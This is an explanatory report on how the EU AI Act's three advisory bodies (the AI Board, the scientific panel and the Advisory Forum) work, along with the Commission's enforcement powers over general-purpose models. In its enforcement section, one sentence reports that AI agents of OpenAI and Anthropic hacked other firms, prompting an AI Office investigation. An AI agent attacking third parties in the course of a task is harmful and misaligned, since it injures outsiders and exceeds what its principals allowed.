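# The AI Board, Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum under the EU AI Act

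## The AI Act, its enforcers and the three advisory bodies

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. National authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive, share enforcement. The Act also sets up three bodies to advise them: the AI Board (the Board), with one representative per member state; a scientific panel (the panel) of up to 60 independent experts; and an Advisory Forum (the Forum) of stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia.

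None of the three bodies enforces the AI Act, so how much their advice matters depends on what the Act covers and what its enforcers can do with that advice.

### What the Act regulates

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that work out from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The rules depend mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second level covers high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or assessing credit. Providers of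 these systems will have to meet detailed requirements before selling them. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure duties. The Act leaves most other systems largely unregulated.

A large language model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single purpose. The same model can draft wedding speeches or be part of a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. The difference between a model and a system matters throughout the Act. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system that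 contains a general-purpose AI model, GPT.

The duties apply to the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. They apply whether or not the provider charges money and wherever it has its headquarters, so they also cover an American company that offers a model in the EU.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

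Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about it, put a copyright policy in place and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

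The Act calls this systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and requires a significant impact on the Union market. That impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. In its questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks more plainly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve.

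The European Commission's *Article 51* page, in the current consolidated text, sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The model can have high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to these. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned notice from the scientific panel.

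For the first route the Act supplies a shortcut. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once the computation that went into training a model exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, that is, ten trillion trillion single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation gives a feel for the number. It puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens this gives

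6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴,

which is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting it, or of learning that it will, under the procedure in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. If the Commission learns of such a model by other means, it may designate it as posing systemic risk. A provider can challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses none despite the compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

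Compute is fairly easy to count, but it is only loosely tied to what a model can do. Better algorithms can make a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as capable as older models above it. The Commission must therefore adjust the threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block) when the state of the art makes that necessary. The second route, the Commission's own decision, also addresses the problem because it does not depend on the threshold. The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks, and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model can therefore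 come into the class largely because many firms depend on it.

Outside experts can contribute most through this second route, because a provider whose model falls below the compute threshold is not automatically required to notify the Commission.

### Who enforces what

National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, each checking systems on its own country's market. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Recital 31 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, calls this power an exclusive competence.

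The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the amended Article 3(47), which defines the Office as a function of the Commission and adds that references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". Any power the Act gives to the Office therefore belongs to the Commission. The Office also serves as the Board's secretariat, so the Board depends on staff of the institution it advises for its meetings and papers.

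The Omnibus changed how supervision is divided between national authorities and the EU. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a software firm in Lisbon builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the Portuguese authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The same-provider rule has exceptions, including systems in critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises AI that EU institutions use.

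The AI Office can now enter business premises, seal records and impose daily penalty payments when supervising the AI systems in its remit. The panel's alerts concern models, and the Office's powers over those are in another part of the Act and work mostly through requests.

### The Commission's powers over models

The Act arranges these powers as a ladder, although the Commission need not climb every rung in every case.

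Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline for its request. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission makes a formal request. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the experts need for their own work.

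If the information is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. It must consult the Board first. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation.

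Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, or that it reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show intent or negligence. It can fine a provider for breaching the substantive rules, and also for withholding information, supplying misleading answers, denying access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* emphasises that refusing a request for information is punishable even if the Commission never finds anything wrong with the model. The Court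 of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission took its first enforcement step on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

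### The dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The governance chapter, which creates the three bodies, and the duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties, through fines or otherwise, until its powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 90, the legal basis for qualified alerts, is in the same part of the Act as those powers and began to apply with them. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

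The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Most of the public argument was about its delay of the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not affect the powers over models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the proposal was under negotiation.

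The Omnibus changed little for the three bodies. Its only amendment to Articles 64 to 68, which cover the AI Office, the Board, the Forum and the panel, is a new Article 64(3). This entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum or number of staff. The Omnibus also left Articles 90 to 93, the Article 51 test, Annex XIII and the fines in Article 101 as they were in 2024.

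The European Parliament and Council of the European Union did change some neighbouring provisions. They simplified the fees that member states may have to pay for the panel's help (Article 69) and gave the Board the job of adopting recommendations on AI literacy (Article 4). They also rewrote Article 56 on codes of practice, the voluntary documents that providers can use to show compliance. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, rather than approving it by a formal implementing act, and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion in its assessment.

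### The three bodies side by side

None of the three bodies can fine a provider, order a measure or compel a company to hand over documents. The panel comes closest to a formal power because the Act attaches a procedure to its alerts, but the European Commission only "may" use its powers after an alert, once it has informed the Board (European Commission, *Article 90*). The Board's influence comes from its members, who must hold relevant powers in their own countries (European Commission, *Article 65*) and who coordinate the national authorities that supervise most AI systems. The Forum has no procedure comparable to the panel's alerts. The table includes the chairs as of November 2026, as named in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

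| | AI Board | Scientific panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | One representative per member state; the European Data Protection Supervisor observes and the AI Office attends, both without a vote | Up to 60 independent experts | Stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia, plus five permanent member organisations |
| Who appoints them | Each member state, for three years, renewable once | The Commission | The Commission |
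| Whom it advises | The Commission and the member states | The AI Office and, on request, national authorities | The Board and the Commission |
| What it can set in motion | Opinions and recommendations, also on its own initiative | A qualified alert about a model; a request that the Commission demand information from a provider | Opinions and recommendations, when the Board or the Commission asks |
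| Chair | Jean Carberry | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Laura Lázaro Cabrera and Catarina Santos Nunes, co-chairs |

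## How member states coordinate and vote in the AI Board

National governments use the Board to influence how the Commission and other member states apply the AI Act. Each of the 27 states sends one representative, who under Article 65 must have enough authority at home to gather information from the national authorities and keep their work consistent. Recital 149 lets states choose anyone from a public entity who has the relevant powers, so the representative can be a ministry official or the head of a regulator.

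The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) allow each member state to name an alternate, who can vote in its representative's place. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which apply much of EU law without being EU members, are observers, as is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions.

The AI Office can admit other countries as observers if the Board and the Commission's services agree. Ukraine first attended in October 2025, according to its Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025). Moldova had observer status by June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*, and first took part that September. Observers may speak but not vote, and the chair can exclude them from all or part of a meeting if members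 ask. The secretariats of two European Parliament committees also asked to become observers, but in March 2025 the Board decided only to analyse the request further, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

### What the Board does

Article 66 lists fifteen tasks that the Board "may" carry out, many of which concern coordination between national authorities. The Board shares expertise among these authorities and tries to align their practices, such as how they run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes where companies can test AI systems before release. It cannot direct a national regulator, and it can support joint activities by market surveillance authorities only if the authorities concerned agree.

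The Board also advises on the Commission guidelines, codes of practice, secondary legislation and technical standards that spell out how to meet the Act's general duties. Standards matter a great deal to companies because a company that follows a European standard formally recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

The Board can issue written opinions and recommendations on any matter relevant to applying the Act, at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. For example, it can recommend changing the list of high-risk uses or revising the banned practices. Member states can also send the Board their opinions on the scientific panel's qualified alerts, and the Board gives the Commission its own opinions on them.

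### How the Board adopts an opinion

The 2024 Rules governed the Board's work up to its meeting in November 2026. Under them, the AI Office drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair and sends it out with the invitation, 30 days before a physical meeting and normally at least ten days before a virtual one. Any representative can suggest an item. If at least three states make a reasoned request, the Office "should" add it, a weaker word than the "shall" used for most of its other duties. The Board adopts the agenda at the start of the meeting and can still change it then.

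The AI Office must send draft opinions and other papers at least seven days ahead. In urgent cases, the chair can approve reducing this to three days. That leaves little time for a representative who has to consult several ministries and regulators at home.

At the meeting, members can comment on the draft before the Board decides. The Board aims for consensus, and the chair may declare a text adopted if nobody objects. Any representative can require a formal vote, in which each state has one vote regardless of its population. Adoption takes a simple majority of the Board's members, not of those present, so an opinion needs 14 votes out of 27. Absences and abstentions therefore have the same effect as votes against. If 20 states attend and vote 13 to 7 in favour, the opinion fails.

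The chair and the AI Office can propose a written procedure when they want a decision without a meeting. They may first invite comments for at least 14 days, and the Office then sets a voting period of at least five working days. Adoption still requires 14 votes, but unlike at a meeting, a state that does not reply counts as agreeing. If nine states approve a text, eight reject it and ten do not reply, the Board adopts it by 19 to 8, although only a third of its members explicitly approved it. Opponents can end the procedure and force a discussion at a meeting only if 14 states request one, the same number needed to reject the text.

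Formal votes appear to be rare. In March 2025 the Board agreed by consensus on its agenda, on a set of joint measures to help companies comply, and on the mandates of several sub-groups. The minutes mostly attribute comments to "several AI Board members" without naming countries. When one representative raised the issue of how detailed the minutes were, the Board agreed that members who wanted their position on record would have to say so when they spoke. Outside readers can therefore see that some states had concerns, but they can seldom tell which states.

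Changing the Rules takes a two-thirds majority, or 18 of the 27 member states. A simple majority can start a review at any time, and a review was also compulsory two years after adoption, in September 2026.

### The sub-groups

Sub-groups of the Board do much of the detailed work. The Act requires two standing sub-groups, whose members come from the national authorities that handle the daily work.

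One of the European AI Board's standing subgroups brings together the market surveillance authorities. It also acts as the Act's administrative cooperation group, a type of forum in which national inspectors coordinate their enforcement of EU product law. Under the Board's Rules, it is independent in that role and can adopt its own recommendations. If a recruitment tool is on sale in several countries, for instance, their authorities can use the subgroup to compare findings and agree on how to interpret the law.

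The other standing sub-group is for notifying authorities, the national bodies that approve and monitor notified bodies. Notified bodies are independent organisations that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A lax authority in one country could let weak notified bodies certify products for the whole EU market, so the authorities have good reason to compare their methods.

The Board can create further permanent or temporary sub-groups. It adopted the first mandates in December 2024 (European Commission, *Second meeting of the AI Board*, 2024). A second batch was working by March 2025. In July 2025 the AI Office asked governments for nominations to a third (European Commission, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, 2025). The sub-groups' subjects include standards, regulatory sandboxes, general-purpose models and the overlap between the AI Act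 and the rules on medical devices.

### From a rotating chair to an elected one

Article 65 requires the chair to be one of the member states' representatives and leaves the method of selection to the Board's rules of procedure. The 2024 version rotated the chair every six months, from Hungary to Poland to Denmark, but only until the end of 2025. The Board was supposed to decide on a lasting method by 1 January 2026.

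The Board set up a sub-group to review the Rules in March 2025, after one representative proposed it, but the member states could not agree in time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, reported that plans for an elected chair had stalled and that Cyprus would probably take the next turn. Cyprus chaired the two meetings in the first half of 2026. Ireland followed in the second half, with Jean Carberry as chair in late 2026. The chair therefore continued to rotate with the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet.

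The Board endorsed new Rules of Procedure on 18 November 2026. It will now elect its chair for a two-year period, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), and the next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will be the first under the new Rules. The announcement gives the change to the chair as one example of the "notable changes" and describes no others, so some of the 2024 voting rules and deadlines may also have changed.

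An elected chair will need the backing of their own government, because only a state's representative can hold the post. A representative who took office in September 2024 finishes a first three-year term in September 2027. If the Board elected that person chair early in 2027, their state would have to renew their appointment as representative for them to serve the full two years as chair.

### What the Board has done since 2024

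The Board first met officially on 10 September 2024, weeks after the Act entered into force, with the new law and the uptake of AI in Europe on its agenda (European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024)). By November 2026 it had met ten times. It met four times in each of 2025 and 2026, twice the annual minimum in the Rules.

The AI Board's part in the Code of Practice on labelling AI-generated content is the best-documented example of its work. The code covers transparency duties such as marking synthetic images so that people and software can recognise them. In September 2025, as drafting began, the AI Office asked governments to nominate members for a Board sub-group on transparency (European Commission, *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, 2025). In March 2026, the experts leading the work presented the Board with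 a second draft, which included contributions that member states had submitted through the sub-group (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026). The Board reviewed the final version in June. On 9 July the Commission and the Board confirmed that the code was adequate, a few weeks before the transparency rules began to apply on 2 August.

The Board had given the code for general-purpose models the same approval on 1 August 2025. Neither date matches a meeting on the European Commission's list, which suggests that the Board used the written procedure both times. If so, some of the states counted as supporting its two most prominent decisions may not have replied. Both decisions also predate the Omnibus's "utmost account" rule, which has not yet been tested in a real disagreement.

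The other documents the Board has endorsed are more technical. One, written with the EU's coordination group for medical devices, answers common questions about how the AI Act and medical device law interact. Three others concern standards. For one of these, each national delegation consulted its authorities and experts, then sent a single response on where companies needed more or clearer standards.

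The Board has repeatedly discussed how slowly member states are setting up national authorities. In March 2025, representatives complained of scarce resources and difficulty finding technical experts, and asked for a more coordinated approach to penalties. They were still discussing the appointment of market surveillance authorities in November 2026. Ireland announced its central regulator, the AI Office of Ireland (separate from the EU's AI Office), only on 30 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, almost a year after the Act's governance chapter began to apply. Until every country has a working authority, the Board's ability to make enforcement consistent is limited.

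Recent AI Board meetings have covered subjects well beyond the Act. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission briefed members on new frontier capabilities, recent AI incidents and its plan for AI and cybersecurity. At the same meeting, members discussed whether market surveillance authorities should second staff to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Subjects in November included industrial policy and the automation of AI research. The chair of the scientific panel and a co-chair of the Advisory Forum also presented their work, an early attempt to connect the three bodies.

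### How independent the Board is of the Commission

The Rules call the Board "an independent advisory group", but it relies on the Commission for almost all of its practical work. The AI Office convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda, circulates the papers and writes the minutes. It also chairs the sub-groups and proposes their mandates, although members may elect a co-chair from among themselves. Chairing the sub-groups is probably its most important role. The standards documents came out of a sub-group, and by the time such a text reaches the Board, the sub-group has already made most of the choices in it with a Commission official as chair.

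Member states hold the formal power in the Board. Only they can vote or change its Rules of Procedure. The chair or any 14 members can require the AI Office to convene a meeting, and 14 votes are enough to adopt an opinion that the Commission opposes. The Office has no veto. It drafts the minutes under the chair's responsibility, and members can object to them.

Little public evidence shows that the states have used this power against the Commission. The Commission's list of documents endorsed by the Board includes no opinion opposing a Commission measure. Governments may mostly agree with the Commission, or they may win their changes while a text is still in draft. Some have wanted more influence at that stage, and in March 2025 several representatives asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. The public record is also unreliable evidence of conflict because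 the Commission's staff write both the meeting notes and the minutes.

The elected chair could give member states somewhat more influence relative to the Commission. Under the rotation, a country typically chaired two meetings before handing over, while the AI Office stayed in place. At the present pace, a chair with a two-year mandate would lead about eight and have time to learn the files and press for items the Commission had not planned to raise.

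## How the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum are chosen and consulted

Governments choose the members of the Board, and the Commission chooses the members of the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of AI providers. The Forum's members represent groups with a stake in the law, and may well work for a provider. The Commission's task with the Forum is to stop any one group from dominating.

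### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the scientific panel. The European Commission decides the number of experts for each two-year term after consulting the Board, and it chose the maximum of 60 for the first term. Members can serve further terms, with no stated limit on how many.

Nationals of 30 countries must hold at least four fifths of the seats on the scientific panel. These countries are the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to both the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the European Economic Area (EEA). The EEA extends the EU's single market to those three. Each of the 30 countries should have at least one national on the panel, and none may have more than three. The minimum does not apply if a country has no suitable applicant, or if meeting it would leave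 gaps in the panel's expertise.

The first panel only just meets that last condition, as 49 of the 60 experts on the European Commission's published list are nationals of the 30 countries, and the minimum is 48. Every member state has at least one expert, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 experts include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They also include the Swiss member, because Switzerland is in EFTA but not in the EEA.

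The quota depends on nationality, not on where people work, so a Swede at an American institute counts as European. If two of the 49 resigned and non-Europeans took their places, the panel would fall below the minimum. The Commission can avoid this because it keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants and must aim for geographic continuity when it replaces someone.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight fields, including model evaluation, offensive cyber risks, the security of providers' own systems and the measurement of training compute. Most appointees work in academia, while others come from public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. Mantas Mazeika, for example, is a research scientist at the Center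 for AI Safety, a non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

The members vote to recommend a chair and vice-chair, and the Commission then makes the appointments. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

### What independence from providers means

Article 68 of the AI Act forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone and requires them to publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Act requires members to be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models but does not define independence.

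Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, experts may not, during their term, be employed by a provider or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The rule covers every provider of an AI system, not only the few companies that train the largest models. A professor with a part-time job at a start-up selling recruitment software, for example, could not serve.

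The June 2025 call stated the ban without that qualifier. Read literally, it would have excluded anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, because a subscription is a contract with a provider. The Regulation is binding and more sensible, but it leaves the Commission to judge which contracts matter.

The Commission's October 2024 draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, but the final text requires only independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). LexisNexis points out that the final rule does not expressly treat work for think tanks or copyright holders as a problem, although both may have strong views on how the AI Office should treat a model.

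Other ties go into the declaration of interests, which for most items covers the past five years. Under European Commission guidance for applicants, officials decide case by case whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

| Expert's tie to a provider | Does Article 10 expressly bar it? | Does the declaration cover it? |
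|---|---|---|
| Works for a provider now | Yes | Yes |
| Has a personal consultancy contract with one | Yes, if it could affect independence | Yes |
| Left a provider's staff three years ago | No | Yes |
| Owns shares in one | No | Yes, above a set value or 5% of the votes |
| Belongs to a research institute that a provider funds | No | Yes |
| Works for an organisation that a provider pays to test models | No | The employer, yes; the testing contract, not clearly |
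| Has a spouse, parent or child who works for one | No | Yes, if it could appear to undermine independence |

Independence is hardest to judge when an expert's organisation tests AI models under contract with their developers. Several organisations specialise in checking advanced models for dangerous abilities, and they usually need the developer's cooperation to do so before release. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the panel's German members, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. People with this background know a great deal about what the AI Office has to assess, but their organisations may depend on developers for access and sometimes for income.

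As worded, Article 10 covers the expert's own job and contracts but does not mention contracts between the expert's employer and a provider. Someone employed by an evaluation organisation therefore has to name that employer in the declaration, but the form has no specific question about the employer's customers. The form does cover "research support" to the expert's institution, including non-monetary support. Free access to a model might count as research support, but a fee for testing is harder to fit under that heading. A cautious applicant would mention the employer's contract under the catch-all question about anything else that could appear to undermine independence.

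The European Commission publishes the declarations together with the members' biographies, but the Implementing Regulation does not require it to publish what officials concluded from the declarations. A reader may therefore learn that an expert has a tie to a company without learning whether the expert has to stay out of work on that company's models.

Before the Commission drafted the rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) called for much stricter ones. In its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. With so much money in the field, they wrote, the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and had to eliminate them. They also warned that providers could get decisions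 overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened that March in a case about a medicine. They said experts with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead.

The legal warning is worth taking seriously, because a provider facing a large fine has strong reason to examine the experts' declarations. Eliminating conflicts of interest entirely would leave the panel knowing less about the models it is supposed to assess, since few people have tested the strongest models without some help from the companies that make them. Excluding experts from particular tasks is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders can trust it only if they can see when the Commission does so.

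The AI Office is developing a more demanding test for a different group, the outside evaluators whom providers of systemic-risk models use for their own risk assessments. It presented a scoring system to 19 evaluation organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, these evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Unlike Article 10, the test covers the organisation and its finances, so an evaluation company could score badly on financial independence even if one of its employees satisfied the panel's rule. The AI Office has said its views may change.

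### How the Commission hands out the panel's work

Under Article 7 of the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission consults the chair of the scientific panel and appoints members to each task based on their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and any security concerns. It may name a rapporteur, who is in charge of the task, and two contributors. It must consult the members first, and they can volunteer.

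Suppose the AI Office wants advice on whether a new benchmark is good enough to classify models. It might choose a benchmarking specialist as rapporteur, with a statistician and a cybersecurity researcher as contributors. If one of them could no longer do the work, the Commission would appoint a substitute. If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether this would compromise the person's existing panel work, and reassign that work if so.

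Members can also start work on their own initiative, including on a qualified alert, but the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Otherwise, it reimburses travel and sometimes subsistence. An expert who spends weeks investigating a suspicious model unprompted is therefore unpaid, which may deter people with full-time jobs elsewhere.

Any three panel members can ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders to gather evidence. The chair may then ask the secretariat to organise it, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what was concluded. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the secretariat. Members adopt the panel's internal rules by simple majority, but only on the secretariat's proposal and with its agreement.

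### Help for national authorities

Under Article 14 of the Implementing Regulation, market surveillance authorities, some of which are short of technical experts, can borrow expertise from the panel.

Suppose the Estonian authority is inspecting a credit-scoring tool and cannot work out why it rejects so many older applicants. It sends the AI Office a request that states the purpose and explains why the panel's help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of the request being complete, so asking the authority for more information postpones the deadline. It considers how much capacity the panel has and whether experts remain available to other countries. If it agrees, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. The AI Office must give reasons for a refusal, and the Regulation provides no appeal to the panel itself.

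The Implementing Regulation allows the panel to include experts in particular economic sectors and in fundamental rights, but the European Commission aimed its first call for experts at general-purpose models. An authority that needs help with a language model inside a product will therefore probably find several suitable experts on the panel, while one that needs an expert in lending or medical imaging may have to look elsewhere.

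### A forum of competing interests

Members of the Advisory Forum are expected to have interests. *Article 67* of the AI Act therefore requires a balanced selection of members from industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), civil society and academia. It also requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between SMEs and larger companies. The article gives no ratios, so the European Commission decides what counts as balanced.

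Five organisations have permanent seats on the Advisory Forum: the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission chose another 174 members from more than 700 applications. According to FRA (2026), these are in addition to the permanent five, so the Forum has 179 members, about three times as many as the panel. The appointed members serve two years and, according to the European Commission, can renew once.

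The Forum has so many members that it will probably have to do its detailed work in smaller groups. It can create standing or temporary sub-groups on particular questions and invite outside experts. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. Its members elect two co-chairs, also for two years, and draw up their own rules of procedure. The Forum has more freedom here than the panel, whose chair and rules both need the Commission's approval.

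The Forum has less freedom to choose its subjects. It prepares opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission asks for them, and Article 67 does not mention opinions on the Forum's own initiative. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum in two situations: when it prepares a formal request for the European standards bodies to write a standard, and when it drafts common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if suitable standards are missing.

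A standard for recruitment tools, for example, might determine how a company has to test for discrimination. Trade unions and disability groups seldom have the staff to follow technical committees for years, and the Forum gives them an earlier chance to comment. The standards bodies also sit on the Forum, so they help advise on requests addressed to them.

### Nine months without either body

The European Commission opened its call for panel members on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It opened the Forum's call a month later, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). Both calls closed on 14 September 2025, six weeks after the Act's governance chapter began to apply, and applicants heard little for months afterwards.

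In April 2026, thirty organisations and five individuals complained to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. The signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Disability Forum. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* said that they had asked the AI Office several times about the timetable and had not received enough information. Meanwhile, the AI Office and the Board were discussing banned practices and high-risk systems mainly between themselves. To contribute, an organisation needed contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how the institutions work, and groups representing the people most affected by AI often have neither. The signatories wanted a timetable and better ways to take part, inside and outside the Forum.

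The European Commission does not appear to have replied publicly. It appointed both bodies on 1 June 2026, and its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), gave no reason for the delay.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which had coordinated the letter, wrote in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the Forum had missed important work in the first half of the year, including guidelines on high-risk systems and the negotiation of the Digital Omnibus. If the Forum had started earlier, it might not have changed either, because the Commission or the Board would first have had to ask for its opinion. But its members would at least have had regular meetings where they could raise objections.

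The delay did not affect the panel's qualified alerts, since Article 90 began to apply only in August 2026, but it did affect the panel's advisory work. The duties of model providers began to apply in August 2025, and for the next ten months the AI Office prepared to enforce them without the experts the Act had provided for.

### Will anyone listen to the Forum?

The Forum first met online on 19 June 2026, still without co-chairs or rules of procedure. ECNL, which has a member on the Forum, was already worried about the Forum's composition. It counted 36 organisations registered as non-profits among the 174 appointed members, about 21%, and concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups working for rights and the public interest.

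The figure is a rough guide to balance. Article 67 calls for a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and universities can count as non-commercial without appearing among the 36. Trade associations also often register as non-profits, so the share for rights groups could be smaller than a fifth. If each appointed member had one vote, a majority would take 88, so the 36 could not win a vote without 52 allies from universities and companies.

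ECNL therefore saw the voting rules and the make-up of the working groups as decisive. It asked whether the Forum would become another lobbying channel for AI companies, and whether the Commission would consult it seriously or only as a formality.

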